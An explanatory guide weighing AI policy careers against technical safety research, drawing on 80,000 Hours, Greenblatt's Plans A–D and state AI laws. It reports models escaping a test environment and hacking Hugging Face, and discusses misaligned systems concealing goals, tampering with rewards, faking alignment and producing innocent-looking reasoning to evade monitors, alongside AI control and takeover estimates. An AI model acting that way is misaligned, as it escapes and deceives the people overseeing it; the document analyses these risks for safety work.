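# Choosing between AI policy work and technical safety research to reduce existential risk

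## The choice between AI policy work and technical safety research

AI policy work and technical safety research are the two main ways people try to reduce the existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on AI policy try to change the rules that governments, international bodies and companies set for AI. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Someone who takes the risk seriously has to decide where to direct their career or donations.

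The people who face this choice vary a lot. A machine learning student could plausibly do either. A mid-career lawyer probably cannot retrain as a research scientist, but could still donate to a laboratory that employs research scientists. A donor faces much the same question as a student, except that the donor chooses whose work to fund.

Much of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also the largest funder in AI safety, as 80,000 Hours discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours interviews people in the field and weighs their views. Nobody can measure how much risk a given career removes, so its rankings are best read as informed opinion.

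### What people in each job do

Policy researchers read, interview people and write about which rules would reduce the largest risks, who would have to support those rules, and how anyone would enforce them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few officials thought about AI. Once AI progress sped up, its researchers testified to Congress on those controls, and its founding director went on to advise the president. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* (2026) presents this as a success, but also reports several experts' warning that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear, and even when a policy passes, outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular report led to it.

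Policy advocates try to get rules adopted by briefing officials, drafting bills, running campaigns and lobbying. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) describes an August 2024 podcast interview in which Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued for SB-1047 and answered objections to it. The California legislature had just passed the AI bill, and the governor had not yet signed it. An advocate's choice of employer matters. In its 2023 review of governance careers, 80,000 Hours pointed out that AI companies probably understand the technology best but also have a commercial stake in the rules. Someone who concludes that AI development should slow down or stop will find it hard to argue for that as a company lobbyist.

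Government service covers a wide range of jobs. In the US Congress, committee staff write much of the legislation in their area, while a member's personal staff handle everything from scheduling to constituents' problems. In the agencies, political appointees set direction and leave with the administration, and career civil servants turn laws into enforceable rules. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026) argues that this last stage, getting the wording right and getting it past other agencies, often delays policy more than a shortage of ideas does. The early years can be dull. According to *The US AI policy landscape* (2025), an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones, but will make contacts and get a sense of how Congress works.

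AI companies also employ policy people, who model threats, write internal rules for releasing models, arrange for outsiders to attack models before release, and deal with regulators. 80,000 Hours surveyed experts on whether someone worried about catastrophe should take such a job. Even those with similar views of the danger disagreed, because most jobs at these companies may also speed up the arrival of powerful systems.

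Technical safety researchers do the same daily work as other machine learning researchers. They write code, train or modify models, design experiments and interpret the results. Some work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some study a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its answers. Others build monitoring meant to catch a system misbehaving even if its training went wrong.

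Then there is technical work that serves policy, usually called technical governance. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* (2026) explains the need for it with a story about chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia had a new chip on the market for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall under the line. The officials knew what they wanted, and the definition let them down. (Political agreement on this subject was unusually easy. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to close another gap, through which companies could use controlled chips remotely. Rules that bind American developers may not find such majorities.)

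People in technical governance write such definitions, design evaluations that test models for dangerous abilities, and look for ways to verify compliance with agreements. In early 2023, for example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release. Both companies had volunteered, but 80,000 Hours noted that the law might one day require such tests. This work applies the skills of technical research to the goals of policy research, so a programmer who prefers policy can keep programming.

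### How each kind of work could lower the risk

Policy work can lower the risk by making safety measures compulsory, slowing development, or coordinating rivals. A legal requirement applies even to developers who would otherwise skip a test to save money. Slower development gives researchers more time to find protections before the systems that need them exist. Coordination addresses a problem that 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) describes as a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies would both prefer that everyone test for six months. Each fears losing the market if it tests and the other does not, so neither tests. A rule that binds both lets each company test without giving the other a chance to get ahead by skipping the tests. Rival states can face the same problem, but no government has the authority to impose a rule on them, so they need an agreement and a way to check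 compliance.

Technical research lowers the risk by producing methods that developers use. Researchers have to find a method that keeps working on systems more capable than the ones they tested it on, and the developers of those systems have to adopt it. Adoption does not require legislation if the method takes little money or time, or if it makes the product better, since companies want systems that follow instructions. But a developer in a hurry can leave out a method that takes a lot of either.

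The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A legislature can require proof that a system is safe, but if nobody knows how to produce that proof, the requirement becomes either a ban or a formality. Even a very good safety technique does little if the most reckless developer ignores it. Estimates of what policy work achieves therefore depend on assumptions about the state of technical research, and vice versa.

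### What one more person adds

The case for joining a field depends on the marginal effect, which is what one more person or dollar would add given everyone already at work. The total good the field does is a poor guide to this, because even an indispensable field may gain little from another recruit if its best projects are already staffed.

A related idea is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. For example, a Senate committee might hire an aide who gets a testing requirement into a bill. The aide's counterfactual effect is the whole difference the clause makes if the runner-up for the job would have left it out, but close to nothing if the runner-up would have written the same clause, however good it is. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could name a large good they had done,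 but they said they more often helped by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one. Real cases like these are harder to judge, because a policy that never happened leaves little evidence, and the organisation admits that it could not check the stories.

Nobody knows how a career will turn out, so the comparison has to use expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point has the same expected value as a certain cut of 0.01 percentage points. Outcomes in which the work makes things worse have negative values.

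80,000 Hours used this reasoning to argue for government careers. A simple promotion model suggested that the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service. Dividing the discretionary federal budget among the roughly 12,000 people in that layer and in political appointments gave $142 million a year each. Multiplying the two figures gives about $8.5 million of budget per year of the average career, even though most employees never reach the top layer.

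The figure is rough. The article describes its method as more of an upper bound, since several officials share control of the same dollar. Its table also implies a budget of about $1.7 trillion, but the text gives $1.2 trillion, and using that lower number would reduce the senior official's share to $100 million. Overseeing more money also does not necessarily mean reducing more risk. The calculation does support the narrower claim that a low chance of promotion does not rule out a government career if the senior posts matter enough.

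### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare ways of doing good often break the marginal effect into three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives, which matters because early effort usually achieves more than late effort. With suitable units, the factors multiply:

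(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The middle terms cancel, as they do in converting miles per hour to miles per day. To use invented numbers, suppose solving the whole problem would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so each 1% solved cuts it by 0.1 points. Two fields work on the problem, one with 1,000 people and one with 250.

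| | Field of 1,000 | Field of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: cut in risk per 1% of the problem solved | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved per 1% more effort | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neglectedness: increase in effort from one more person | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Cut in risk from one more person | 0.002 points | 0.004 points |

The smaller field is half as tractable, but a newcomer enlarges it by four times the percentage, so the newcomer does twice as much good there. Adding the scores for scale, neglectedness and tractability would not show this. It would also give a high score to a huge, neglected problem that is impossible to solve, whereas multiplying them correctly gives zero.

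People using this framework can easily count crowding twice, because when asked how tractable a field is, they tend to imagine what one more person could do in it. That already depends on how crowded the field is, so they shouldn't then multiply by neglectedness. In the table, tractability refers to a 1% increase in effort, which means ten people in the larger field and two or three in the smaller.

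The importance row is the same in both columns, and importance is nearly the same for policy work and technical research, since both aim to reduce the same risk. Policy may still be somewhat more important because, as 80,000 Hours observes, good governance would also help against deliberate misuse of AI, lasting totalitarian rule and the possible suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though highly uncertain, that such things make up most of the danger, and anyone who believes that should give policy a higher figure for importance. For everyone else, the choice depends on tractability, neglectedness, the harm each kind of work might do, and personal fit, meaning how well a person would do the job compared with others who might do it. Fit can easily decide the matter. Someone three times as productive as the average recruit in the larger field would cut the risk by 0.006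 points there, which makes it the better choice for them.

A donor can make the same comparison for an extra dollar instead of an extra person. But money for AI safety is growing fast, and 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers to assess projects. A dollar spent years later does less than the table suggests.

### How the advice has changed

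Miles Brundage made an early case for policy work in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), written for 80,000 Hours while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called policy "just as important" as the technical problem and relatively more neglected, since the number of technical researchers had recently grown dramatically. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems rather than things like driverless cars. He also thought policy research was more valuable than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

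In 2018, 80,000 Hours published a numbered list of ten priority career paths, with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second, although the summary did not say that the numbers were a ranking. In 2019, its *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* called government work a high-risk, high-reward option with room for hundreds of people, and said there was "a chance" that it would achieve little. The 2023 revision changed this to "a significant chance". The organisation's review of governance careers, also from 2023, stressed that the field had no roadmap and few concrete proposals ready for adoption.

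In August 2024, 80,000 Hours announced that governance and policy had swapped places with technical research and now ranked first, so technical research must have moved into first place by then. It gave nine reasons, some of them about what policy can do. Even after a breakthrough on alignment, rules would probably be needed to ensure that developers applied it consistently. Faster progress and fiercer competition might call for deliberate decisions about the pace of development, to give safety research more time. Governance was also relevant to the wider range of dangers already mentioned.

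80,000 Hours also cited the opportunities for newcomers to policy work. The field was less developed than technical research, the number of jobs was rising especially quickly, and governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier. It had become clearer that policy jobs inside AI companies could affect how the technology progressed. Companies had also begun to resist legislation to reduce risks, so its advocates might need more support. Finally, among people 80,000 Hours respected, many experts had grown enthusiastic about technical governance, and people with technical track records were choosing governance because they expected to make a bigger difference there.

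Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Industry resistance gives advocates more to do but makes each of them less likely to succeed. A surge in jobs makes the field easier to enter, but it becomes less neglected as people join. The migration of technical people into policy is weak evidence if they were reading the same advice as everyone else. The announcement gave no estimate of how far ahead policy was, and 80,000 Hours added that technical research would "easily be many people's best option" if they were a good fit for it.

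In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still ranked governance first and technical research second by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit. It cautioned that the best openings in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most of those in a higher-ranked one.

80,000 Hours' current position is less definite. Its *Top career paths*, as it stood in June 2026, lists more than twenty paths with no explicit ranking. It splits the former governance path into several, including policy research, government service, advocacy and technical governance. Six paths labelled "key bottleneck" come first, among them technical governance, grantmaking, US electoral politics and AI safety fieldbuilding, which means training people and building organisations for the field. Gertler, in *Building the field of AI safety*, argues that fieldbuilding is badly neglected because so many qualified people go into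 direct work instead. Technical safety research, advocacy, policy research and government service lack the label and appear further down in a mostly alphabetical list. The site's menu that month still showed governance above technical research, without calling this a ranking, and 80,000 Hours did not say whether the new list replaced the old order. The list gives someone choosing in late 2026 a reason to consider technical governance seriously, but it does not explicitly compare ordinary policy jobs with ordinary research jobs.

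## Judge how far technical research can reduce the risk without new policy

Choosing between research and policy jobs requires a view on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, technical researchers could remove most of the danger without new policy. If it is very hard, they will run out of time unless somebody slows development down. Specialists disagree so widely about the difficulty that the better choice can depend on whose estimate you accept.

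### How hard alignment might be

The most pessimistic specialists think that researchers cannot solve alignment before dangerous systems arrive unless development slows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical research on alignment, has shifted its whole strategy to communications. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites this shift as a sign that the field is reconsidering advocacy. MIRI moved away from its speciality, which suggests that its staff mean what they say. But they were pessimists long before the shift, so it adds little evidence for someone who does not already share their view of the problem.

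Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives a fuller argument in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in the time the current pace allows. A clever system with the wrong goals might realise this and conceal them until it no longer needed to, so its developers would test it, find nothing and carry on. Kokotajlo also expects several changes of basic design, each with many training runs, before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Developers may have to stop and start again more than once, and a safe system may take longer to build than an unsafe one. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

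His most striking recent evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a separate company. A leading developer evidently could not keep its own models inside a test. The incident is weaker evidence for the argument about concealment, because people found out about it.

Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's argument should put most of their hope in a slowdown. Technical skills are also useful for achieving one. He asks people who understand hardware to build devices that verify compliance with an agreement, kits that restrict a data centre to running existing models, and auditing tools that preserve privacy.

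The CeSIA essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as saying that five years ago he thought fixing misalignment would take some brilliant insight. He now thinks that specialists know "a list of 40 things", none of which seem that hard, and that a company that did them all would probably not have much of a problem left. But he has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or desire to do.

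This is one specialist's impression, but there is some evidence for the second half of it. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The 24 points between those figures need no discoveries, since at least one company already does each of the things involved. (The points measure practices, and nobody knows how much risk each of them removes.)

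Anthropic has also made a mistake that better procedures would have prevented. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and safety staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. This check stops working if training rewards reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally trained models this way more than once.

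If Shlegeris is right, another person would do the most good by getting known safety measures adopted, whether by working on laws that require them, taking a job inside a company, or making the measures cheaper. But he may be right only about systems not much more capable than today's. The CeSIA essay argues that companies already know enough to act, but concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably.

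In the most hopeful view, developers can catch and correct misalignment as they go, with the kind of research they already do. Researchers at Anthropic have described a procedure in which developers audit the model at several points in training, using many methods at once, including the study of its internal computations. If they see warning signs, such as the model tampering with its rewards or pretending to be aligned, they make a quick guess at the cause, rewind the training and try again until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they instead try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

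How well this works depends on how accurate the audits are and how often training produces a misaligned model. As an invented example, suppose an audit catches 80% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If 20% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, then out of 100 attempts, 80 aligned models and 4 misaligned ones pass, so about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts produce one, 10 aligned models and 18 misaligned ones pass, so about 64% are misaligned. The same audit is therefore a real protection only if alignment is fairly easy.

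Today's leading models mostly appear aligned in their behaviour, which supports the optimists. Even the head of CeSIA agrees that they appear aligned, but complains that companies have published very little about how they achieved it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the methods will carry over to more capable systems. Someone who expects them to carry over can justify doing ordinary safety research and has less reason to enter policy for the sake of alignment.

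Another researcher matters most if the field would otherwise fall just short of solving alignment. One more person adds little if current methods will be enough, or if the problem needs thirty more years and the world has five. Nobody knows how close the field will come, so pessimism about alignment is a reason to place less value on technical research, but not zero.

According to the essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people who expect catastrophe under current race conditions tend to work for a slowdown. Those who think a little safety effort will be enough, or that it is at least easier to get than an international agreement, tend to work on safety. Opinions also cluster because people know others who think as they do, so ten pessimists from one office are weaker evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

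### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked on these questions with Shlegeris, has tried to estimate how much AI risk depends on political will, meaning decision-makers' readiness to make sacrifices to reduce that risk. In October 2025 he ranked scenarios from Plan D, with the least will, to Plan A, with the most. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to get safety measures adopted. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. According to the CeSIA essay, he put the chance that AI systems seize control from humans at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

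In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors, including Kokotajlo, used the same letters in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call this a recommendation and not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan A has since gone up to about 19%, while his figure for Plan D has stayed at about 45%. The relative reductions are:

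(45 − 7) ÷ 45 = 84%

(45 − 19) ÷ 45 = 58%

The benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A has fallen from 38 percentage points to 26. The risk that remains if politicians do nearly everything right has almost tripled, which leaves more for technical researchers to do even in that case.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. The table gives his definitions and estimates as Hamamoto (2026) reports them in *What Is AI 2040?*, with the chance of avoiding takeover converted to a takeover risk. His definitions may not exactly match Greenblatt's from 2025. Plan C+ is a variant of Plan C with domestic regulation.

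| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Chance that it happens (five authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree on a slowdown, verify it, and make AI research transparent | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the wider lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows development by at least two months | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
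| C | The leading company spends at least a month of its lead on safety, with no domestic regulation | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His co-authors' numbers differ a lot from his. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at 90%, twice Greenblatt's figure. Under Plan C, the estimates range from about 20% for Greenblatt to about 70% for Larsen and Kokotajlo. They disagree this much despite having spent months writing one scenario together, so more reading is unlikely to give a newcomer a firm number.

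Few policy careers end in a treaty, so the size of each step matters when choosing a career. On Lifland's figures, going from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk by 47 points, but someone who expects only to help pass a national law should count the 20 points between Plan D and Plan C+. Most of those 20 points come from the leading company being willing to slow down at all, since regulation lowers the risk only from 60% to 55%.

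Greenblatt's figures may be an even stronger reason to work on what companies do. Taken at face value, his 20% for Plan C and 19% for Plan A would mean that one willing company could achieve nearly as much as a treaty. But the two figures come from different parts of the scenario and may not be comparable.

None of these gaps is the effect of one person's work. By Greenblatt's figures, takeover risk would fall by 26 percentage points if the world moved from Plan D to his revised Plan A, but one person can take credit only for how much they change the probability of that move. If an advocate raised that probability by 0.01 percentage points (an invented figure), the expected cut in takeover risk would be 0.0001 × 26 = 0.0026 percentage points.

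A technical researcher whose methods help only under Plan D, which Greenblatt thinks is 28% likely, would match the advocate by cutting the risk under that plan by 0.0026 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.009 percentage points, from 45% to 44.991%. Nobody can measure an effect that small in either career. Without this comparison, the 84% figure doesn't show that policy work is better.

The gap also overstates how much advocates could reduce the risk by getting an agreement signed. If the United States and China manage a verified slowdown, governments are probably unusually competent in other ways too. An agreement forced on reluctant governments might reduce the risk by less.

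Political will lowers the risk in Plan A largely because it gives researchers the time and computing power to do technical safety research. In Lifland's comparison, Plan D gets 200 researcher-years of safety work and computing power equal to 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year. Plan A gets a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years.

### What researchers can do in each world

*AI 2040* rates Plan D the most likely scenario. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris, of Redwood, draws on conversations with his colleague Greenblatt to describe this scenario at a company where ten employees worry about catastrophic misalignment and their employer mostly does not. The ten can gather concrete evidence of the danger, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape or cause disaster, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would be as comfortable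 as possible deferring to.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines a small safety team inside an AI company with only 3% of the company's computing power. The team's safety measures must not slow colleagues down, or the company will drop them. He therefore recommends research on methods that such a team can run by itself. Much of Redwood's work on AI control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model can do, aims to develop such methods.

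People outside the company can help by doing research that the ten inside it can adopt. If one careless company is far ahead, he thinks the responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize such research over making their own models safer. If several companies are level and only some are careless, concerned staff at a careless one should focus on preventing disaster there and leave general research to others.

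Several people who replied to the essay thought this too optimistic. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, because even finding out what another team is doing means bothering that team. The commenter expected the ten to get perhaps 0.3% of the computing power, but agreed that they could do useful safety work with it and thought they could probably monitor the company's internal use of its models after the fact. Another warned that managers might learn to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

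The discussion is also relevant to choosing where to apply. One contributor usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, and thinks an extra person at Anthropic, which has many, does much less to get safety methods adopted. Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

Researchers can attempt more when there is more political will. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, sets out a sequence for Plan A. Researchers first build strong control systems, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams acting as attackers try to break the arrangement. They then use better training data and study models' internals to produce honest, cooperative AIs about as capable as top human experts. Huge numbers of those AIs do alignment research and work towards systems whose safety people can understand or even prove.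 Under Plan C, the leading company would have about a year to do as much of this as it could.

### Why methods and adoption depend on each other

Since safety methods need adoption and safety rules need methods, a simple product can show which of the two is scarcer. Suppose that avoiding takeover takes both a method that works and its adoption by every developer able to build a dangerous system. Then:

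chance of success = chance that a working method exists × chance that developers adopt it if it exists

An extra percentage point on one factor is worth more when the other factor is high. The percentages below are invented, but they match beliefs people hold.

| Belief | Working method | Adoption | Chance of success | Gain from one more point on the method | Gain from one more point on adoption |
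|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods work, but companies skip them | 60% | 20% | 12% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Alignment is hard, but companies would use a solution | 10% | 60% | 6% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Research is on course and companies cooperate | 80% | 80% | 64% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

In the top row, which is close to Shlegeris's view, adoption is the scarcer factor, and raising it by a point does three times as much good as raising the other by a point. In the bottom row the two are equal, so the better choice depends on which one a given person can raise more.

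The middle row seems to imply that pessimists like MIRI's staff should do technical research, which is the opposite of what they have concluded. They can reply that the table leaves out how hard it is to gain a point. One more researcher might raise the chance of finding a method by a thousandth of a point. An advocate who helps bring about a slowdown might raise it ten times as much, by a hundredth of a point, because every researcher would have more time.

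Even a real technical solution might need help from policy. The people who run AI companies don't want to die, so they have a reason to build a safe system if someone shows them how. But a company might still reject a slow method in the middle of an international crisis, or one that it suspects is a rival's trick to hold it back.

Technical people can also increase adoption of safety measures by making them easier to implement. The head of CeSIA, who argues for more advocacy, still recommends that engineers build a shared library of safety techniques that companies such as Mistral, or Chinese developers, could add with little effort. If a measure takes a week to implement instead of six months, a developer may adopt it without any law, and a legislator who wants to require it will face weaker objections.

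A company could obey a rule that stops development without knowing how to align anything, but alignment research would still be needed if the rule later collapsed. *AI 2040* covers this case as Plan S, an indefinite halt to work on more capable systems. It says Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but favors Plan A because a halt would probably collapse within about a decade. During the halt, alignment researchers would have only older systems to study, so they would have made less progress by the time the race resumed.

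### Whether AI will take over the research

The head of CeSIA also argues that AI will speed up technical safety research and some policy research, but will not by default speed up agreement, because officials come to accept a view through repeated contact with people they trust. On this argument, agreement becomes the bottleneck as research speeds up, so people should move into policy work to build it.

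Kokotajlo also expects AI to do most of the research. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve alignment in a few years, but only if those AIs are themselves aligned and not deceiving anyone. Someone has to make the first generation trustworthy, or at least find ways to check its work, before it can help with the rest, and humans will have to do much of that.

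Alignment may also be harder to automate than other AI research. A person or AI system trying to make a model more capable can run a benchmark and see within hours whether a change helped. But the alignment failures that worry Kokotajlo don't show up in tests, so an automated researcher could produce many plausible papers without anyone knowing which were right. In that case, automation would speed up capabilities research sooner than alignment research.

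The claim about persuasion is better supported, though AI can draft briefings and answer objections. As evidence, the CeSIA essay says that people ignore even forecasters with good records, such as those behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. That scenario changed less than the project hoped, but it was hardly ignored. 80,000 Hours reports that millions of people read it, including Vice President Vance.

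Automation strengthens the case for policy in one respect. Once AI systems do the research, the amount of safety research depends mostly on how much computing power companies give it. Under Plan D, that could be as little as 1% of their resources. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project suggested a rule in August 2026 that would reserve perhaps 25% of computing power for transparent safety work. Such a rule could multiply the automated effort many times over, which no individual researcher could do.

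This argument counts against technical projects that an AI system could redo in an afternoon two years from now, but it does not justify moving everyone out of technical work. Research on how to check AI systems' work becomes more valuable as automation approaches, because people need it before they can safely hand over anything else. A short deadline also doesn't favour policy for everyone. If AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate, a newcomer to policy has about two years to earn officials' trust. Someone who already has that trust is in a much better position to act on the argument.

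### How technical research can do harm

Technical safety research can speed up the development of dangerous AI systems. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into AI development.

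Control research could have a similar effect. A company that can get useful work out of a model it doesn't trust has less reason to wait until it trusts the model.

The usual reply, which is fair for most projects, is that companies employ many more people to make models capable than to make them safe, and would soon have found anything profitable on their own. But a small acceleration can still matter. Under Plan D, only about a year separates automated coding from AI capable of takeover, so a result that brings takeover-capable AI forward by a week takes away about 2% of the time everyone else has left. The research is worthwhile only if it helps them enough to outweigh the lost time.

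A researcher cannot avoid the problem just by choosing work that companies like. One of the replies to Shlegeris suggested safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. A company will adopt such measures without a law because they help it sell the model. Tools for auditing models, or for verifying an agreement between countries, add less to this problem because they do little to make a model more capable.

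Research can also make an unsafe product look safe. Anthropic's accidental training on its models' reasoning shows how staff with no bad intent could train away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. The audit procedure described earlier has the same weakness, because a team that rewinds and retrains its model until it passes might end up with an unsafe model that is good at passing. *AI 2040* predicts something like this under Plan C, where it describes the safety teams as too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

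Defenders of safety research answer that a company in a race would launch the model even without a reassuring report. They can add that much of the research makes products look worse. The head of CeSIA shows policymakers an experiment on misaligned behaviour by AI agents in every presentation, and considers it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerous. But a careless company can stop its staff from publishing such results, as another commenter on Shlegeris's essay pointed out, so this kind of work may be safer if people outside the company do it.

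The danger of false reassurance is greatest where the people who train a model also choose the tests and announce the results. Researchers can reduce this danger by keeping some of their tests away from the training team. They can also have colleagues deliberately build models with hidden flaws, audit those models, and publish how many of the flaws the audit missed.

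## Judge whether policy work changes what governments and companies do

Policy work can spread safety methods only if governments pass rules and companies then change what they do. Groups that worry about catastrophic AI have lobbied in the United States and Europe for several years, long enough to judge their record. They have helped pass some laws, most of them weaker than they wanted, and helped stop Congress from overriding those laws. It is much less clear how much this has lowered existential risk, or how many of these outcomes would have happened without them.

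### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 1047 was the first big test. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of its sponsors. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over a state bill. They wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

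Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, used this approach in a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The expert report and SB 53 probably wouldn't exist without the fight over SB 1047, so the people who campaigned for the vetoed bill deserve some credit for the later one. But they got much less than they had asked for. SB 53 itself lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

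SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the duties. The larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish safety assessment results before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

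None of these duties forces a company to delay or cancel a dangerous model. The leading developers were already publishing safety plans before the law took effect in January 2026. The main change for them is that they now risk a fine if they stop publishing or lie about whether they follow their plans.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines reportable incidents mainly by consequences such as death or injury, and the agents had only broken into another company's computers. Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047. Wiener is not a neutral judge, and nobody can show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Still, it is a bad sign if a law meant to collect evidence about dangerous AI does not require companies to report an incident like this.

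*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes the best case for disclosure laws. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law gives them evidence for writing better rules later. How well this works depends on what officials decide after the law passes, such as which companies it covers, how detailed the safety plans must be, and which incident reports deserve urgent attention. A policy researcher can therefore sometimes do more by going to work for the enforcer than by writing another report. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

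New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. State assembly member Alex Bores was its lead sponsor. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, although 84% of people in one poll supported the bill. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 but intends to bring it back.

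Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. That can't fully explain New York's law, because legislators there were already working on their bill when California finished its own. But states copy one another, which makes work in one state more valuable than the state's size suggests. Copying also makes counting laws misleading. Three states with nearly the same law haven't cut the risk three times as much as one, because the same few companies already had to comply with the first.

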